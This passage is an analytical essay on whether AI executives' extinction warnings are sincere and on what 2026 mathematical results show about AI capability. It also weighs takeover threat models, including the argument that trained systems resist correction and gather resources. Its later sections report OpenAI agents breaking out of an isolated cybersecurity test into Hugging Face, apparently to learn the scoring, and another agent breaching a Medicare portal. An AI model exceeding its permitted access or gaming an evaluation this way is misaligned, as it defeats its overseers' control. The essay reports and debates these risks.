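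In mid-September he named the two outcomes he most feared, as Scribner reported: that humans lose control of AI, and that a single person, company or country uses it to impose its views on everyone else. He called the way between them a "narrow middle path". The second fear is an odd one for a salesman to raise, because OpenAI could be that company. But raising it also lets him present OpenAI as the responsible alternative.

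OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public offers a slightly better test of sincerity. A company using fear to raise capital would want to sell soon after issuing its warnings. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Altman called a share sale "ill-timed" because of the safety concerns and said it would not happen before 2027. He also said he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause development. Delaying the sale by some months is a smaller sacrifice than Coxon's resignation, and the promise about investors has required no sacrifice so far, but the delay is at least what one would expect if the warnings were sincere.

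### Investors or the public

The warnings have not made the industry popular. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and Gallup found at least 71% opposed to having one in their own area. This unpopularity doesn't prove that the executives mean their warnings, even if frightening people seems a terrible way to sell them something.

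The polls can't support that conclusion. They were about data centres, and 77% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices, which have nothing to do with extinction. Opinion also turned in February and March, half a year before Coxon's post. Lichtenberg thinks the existing anger helps explain why that post drew more than 100 million views when Leike's very similar one had drawn 6.1 million. On this account, hostility to the industry made people more receptive to the warning rather than resulting from it.

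A more direct answer to the objection from unpopularity is that the pitch was never meant for the public, as Gizmodo's April article argued about jobs. Serazio ties the pitch to the enormous sums the companies need and to the share sales that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering. Investors paying for the most valuable companies in history want the most powerful technology in history, he reasons, and "what could be more powerful than an extinction-level technology?" Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) likewise treats hype as a structural part of an economy run on venture capital. If that is right, the pitch can succeed with investors even if the public hates it.

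This makes the sales reading consistent with the polls, but the reading now needs evidence about investors. They kept putting in money, so the warnings didn't scare them off. That doesn't show the warnings attracted them, since revenue and better models would attract the same money. Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during the September alarm, the opposite of what a sales tactic is meant to achieve, though a few days of trading can't settle much. A fundraising document that uses the danger as a selling point would settle the question, as would investors saying that the danger persuaded them to invest.

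### Why a motive does not make a warning false

Serazio says the warnings can be part of the pitch "intentional or not", and rejects the assumption behind much of the quarrel that an executive must be either frightened or selling. The two often go together because someone who thinks AI will be immensely powerful has reason both to fear it and to start a company that builds it. If they also believe their own company is the most careful, raising money starts to feel like a safety measure. An executive can think this way without lying, but needs to be wary of the reasoning because each step happens to favour what they already wanted to do.

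Self-interest changes how much a warning should count as evidence. A warning is informative to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real. If Altman would say the same thing either way because it helps OpenAI, his warning should not change a listener's estimate of the danger. People who hear "sales tactic" and conclude "nothing to fear" make the mistake of lowering their estimate. Phillips makes the point with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf still came after the false alarms. Kokotajlo and Coxon deserve more weight because they made sacrifices to speak, but this shows only that they believed their warnings, and whether they were right depends on what the systems can do.

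## Do the warnings exaggerate what AI can do?

Novak gave his view of AI's abilities in a July 2025 Gizmodo article, *Billionaires Convince Themselves AI Chatbots Are Close to Making New Scientific Discoveries*. Copies of the article lack a byline, but Mind Matters, a site for news about natural and artificial intelligence, attributes it to Novak and dates it to 15 July. He was attacking the billionaires' boast that chatbots would soon make discoveries, but his reasons, if sound, would also weaken the warnings, because a machine incapable of a new thought is unlikely to outwit humanity.

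### Vibe physics

Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, described on the All-In podcast his long conversations with ChatGPT and with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. He called what he was doing "vibe physics", after "vibe coding", in which programmers let an AI write their software from loose instructions. He took the conversations to the edge of what is known in quantum physics and then looked for breakthroughs. He thought he had come "pretty damn close" to some. He reasoned that if an amateur could get that far, professional physicists should get further, especially with the new Grok 4, which he had not yet managed to use.

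Novak's best evidence against Kalanick was Kalanick's own description of working with Grok. When Jason Calacanis, one of the hosts, asked whether the models could produce a novel theory, Kalanick said no. He compared getting Grok to accept one of his ideas to pulling a donkey, and said he had to "double and triple check" everything. Kalanick blamed Grok's attachment to conventional wisdom, while Novak blamed the limits of the technology. Musk had recently been impressed by Grok's answers to materials science questions that he said no book covered. Novak hinted that Musk had mistaken the limits of his own understanding for the limits of science.

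That would have been enough to rebut Kalanick, but Novak also made two claims about the technology. He wrote that tools like ChatGPT could not make scientific discoveries on their own, a claim about the summer of 2025 that Kalanick had just conceded. He also wrote that a large language model "can't achieve new ways of thinking", a claim he didn't limit to any period.

His reason was that chatbots only produce whichever word is likeliest to come next. This is roughly right as a description of the output. A language model takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. But this doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. To give the correct next line of a proof a high probability, a model needs some way of telling what follows from the previous lines. Human mathematicians also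 write proofs one word at a time. "Likeliest" is also misleading for newer models, because developers train them further by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. As a result, these models often favour words that tend to lead to a solution, whether or not people commonly write them.

Novak also cited a paper that Apple released that June on "large reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He quoted its finding that they suffer "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". This is better evidence than the next-word argument because it comes from tests of the models. Still, a collapse above some level of difficulty implies the models coped below it, and tests of early-2025 models can't show where later ones will fail. Novak also suggested that Apple understood the technology's limits better than most companies. Apple was then facing criticism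 for its timid investment in AI, so it had a commercial reason to welcome bad news about the technology, just as its rivals had a reason to boast.

Many people better qualified than Novak shared his doubts. Earlier in 2025, Marcus wrote in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* that he expected AI to be valuable to future Nobel laureates but "highly" doubted that it would conceive and carry out Nobel-calibre work alone within a few years.

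### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ such pairs. Erdős found that a well-chosen grid gives slightly more, about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ for some constant $c$. The part of that exponent above 1 shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that this must happen for every arrangement. The model showed instead that, for some fixed number $\delta$ greater than zero, there are arrangements of ever more points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs.

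Both mathematicians and a computer have checked the announced proof. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, which lists OpenAI as its only author. A group of mathematicians then simplified the argument and checked it again. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a companion paper that OpenAI requested, the combinatorialist Noga Alon called the solution "an outstanding achievement" and guessed that everyone in his field had thought about the problem. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes how an AI pipeline wrote a 14,831-line version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. This version assumes only two older theorems, whose statements the researchers compared by hand with the original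 sources.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system that later worked on the problem, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, it carried forward its partial results and failed attempts, and it ended with a 22-page draft built around the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. The system's builders had the advantage of knowing that the problem could be solved. But Gemini is a language model that produces text a piece at a time, as Novak described, and it still reached the idea.

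In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Checking a counterexample takes little more than computing that factor and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this one is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites the counterexample alongside OpenAI's 1 August announcement of ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

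These results show that language models can make discoveries, so Novak's general claim is out of date. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said that an AI had produced the unit distance result autonomously. Novak's claim about what chatbots could do in July 2025 still stands, since nothing from 2026 bears on it.

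Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used known mathematical tools, although their use on this problem appears to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". A defender of Novak might therefore argue that the disproof doesn't show "new ways of thinking". RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* had proposed a demanding test in June 2025: a conceptual idea that people can grasp once someone explains it and then build on, as they did with natural selection. The disproof passes part of that test, since mathematicians understood it well enough to simplify it, but it isn't a conceptual advance on the scale of natural selection. Very little human mathematics is, and a definition of new thinking that excludes applying known tools in a field where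 nobody had thought to use them would also exclude the work of most published mathematicians.

None of this supports Kalanick's claimed breakthroughs, because he never stated a result that a physicist could check. Checking distinguishes the unit distance proof from a long, flattering chat. A month after Kalanick's podcast appearance, the New York Times examined the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced that he was an undiscovered mathematical genius. FlowingData's *Man convinced of genius by chatbot* (2025) notes that it took 90,000 words for this to start looking doubtful. People with training are fooled too. Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, describes how the science communicator Paul Sutter unknowingly presented AI hallucinations to a room of colleagues. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, quoted in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, found that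 an AI-assisted physics paper was nonsense and expects many more to pass peer review because they "look technically correct". Novak was right about vibe physics, and his scorn for it didn't depend on his theory of language models.

### Ordinary work

In April 2026 Gizmodo conceded that AI could disrupt white-collar work. The July article had made the technology sound much less useful, saying that those who understand AI best are "the least excited about using it". The two articles don't strictly contradict each other, because software can take over much office work without having an original idea. But the concession makes it hard to dismiss the executives' warnings about jobs as empty.

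The mathematical results are a poor guide to how well AI does office work. A proof is either valid or not, so a system can fail hundreds of times and keep the one attempt that works. Market reports and legal briefs are harder to check conclusively, and mistakes in them can go unnoticed for a long time. The warnings about jobs could still be right even if AI doesn't match skilled staff, since an employer may accept somewhat worse work at a much lower price.

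### From capable systems to extinction

Safety advocates begin with the trend in AI's abilities. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) points out that each generation of OpenAI's models has been more intelligent than the last in any ordinary sense of the word. He grants that the improvement will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below human ability.

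The rest of the argument is about control, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give its best-known version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a model until it behaves well in training rather than writing its goals into it, so they may end up with a system whose aims only resemble the intended ones. Almost any aim is easier for a system to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and harder to achieve once it has been switched off, so a capable system has reason to gather resources and resist correction even if it isn't aiming to harm anyone. If it is also much more capable than the people overseeing it, they can't stop it, and humanity survives only if the system's aims happen to be compatible with that. Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence.

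Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, used to object that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, now counts his old arguments among the first ones that come to mind, which people worried about AI answered long ago. He remains very unsure how large the danger is. Richard Seymour makes a more careful form of the same objection when he criticises researchers for treating a model's "goals" as real causes. But the argument for extinction risk requires only that systems reliably act as if they were pursuing something, whether or not they have inner desires.

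Some capable AI systems have already pursued a goal their makers had not set, by means their makers had not allowed. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, although they were supposed to stay isolated. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Eight months before the break-in, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) had complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for doom rested on theory and analogy. The break-in gave that case some evidence, but it is not evidence that people would be unable to stop such systems, since people stopped these agents.

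A sceptic can take incidents like this seriously without seeing them as signs of the apocalypse. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) wrote about another OpenAI agent, which had breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He thinks the real danger is mundane and that the companies' preoccupation with a coming "machine god" makes it worse. Ordinary security work may well fix a badly contained agent. That would be reassuring about today's agents, but we would learn little from it about the more capable ones that the advocates fear.

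In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI will presumably become superintelligent one day, but he doubts that it would try to take over any time soon. He says that even a superintelligence with a motive would need a way to kill every last person, and that he has never seen anyone explain well how it could do that. He thinks the people who predict a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

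In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025, a superintelligence releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker (2026) quotes it at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* to show how far-fetched he finds it. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because every detail has to come true. People who give these warnings usually reply that they don't need the details, because a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to name the winning moves. That explains why they needn't supply a detailed scenario, but it doesn't show that an AI's advantage over people would be as large as a champion's over a beginner, in a contest that takes factories, materials and time as well as cleverness. Marcus has found the weakest part of the case, but he has shown only that extinction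 is hard to bring about. An existential catastrophe could also leave many people alive but permanently without power over their future.

Pinker objects to an earlier step in the argument. In Pinker (2026), *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", though he accepts in the subtitle that AI's dangers are real. In the part of the letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker says that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased without limit. He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that abilities rise together in practice, since the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and political forecasts. He adds that Pinker has been doubting further progress since 2019, and that the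 models kept improving.

The record of prediction favors Alexander. Pinker's point about experiment is harder to dismiss, and the mathematical results do little to weaken it, because mathematics needs no laboratory. A system that can settle an 80-year-old problem by reasoning alone may still need experiments to design a working pathogen. But it wouldn't need a laboratory to break into the computers that much of the modern world runs on.

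In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces a podcast with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. It probably doesn't, but people who warn about AI argue that power is a means to other ends, so they can agree with Shermer and still be worried.

### Odds without a method

The warnings sound most scientific when they come with a percentage. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, collects several. Daniel Kokotajlo has put his p(doom) at 70%. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, said his moved between 5% and 50%. Hubinger said above 10% in September but had once said about 80%. Altman has said he never knew how to put a number on it. Wright complains that the percentages make hunches look like statistics. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling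 them "moods with decimal points". Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares them with 1970s computer models that lent "illusory objectivity" to predictions of worldwide famine.

The figures measure different things. Hubinger's 10% was for the death of all humans within a decade, while his 80% was for existential risk, which is broader and had no deadline. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% was for things going catastrophically wrong. Treating these numbers as rival answers to one question suggests more precision than the people who gave them did.

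Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks a 10% chance of doom is "not unreasonable", also says nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. That is a fair objection to precise figures, but it doesn't support a low one, because someone who says the chance is practically zero has no better method. The case for concern doesn't need much precision either. Gowers notes that cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives on average, and a person could accept that calculation while thinking Kokotajlo's 70% estimate absurd.

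Harford describes one attempt to produce better estimates. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project whose AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These figures are much lower than most of the insiders' numbers, though these forecasters were also answering a different question. The advantage of their approach is that people can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and a forecaster who does badly on those has less claim to be believed about the end of the world.
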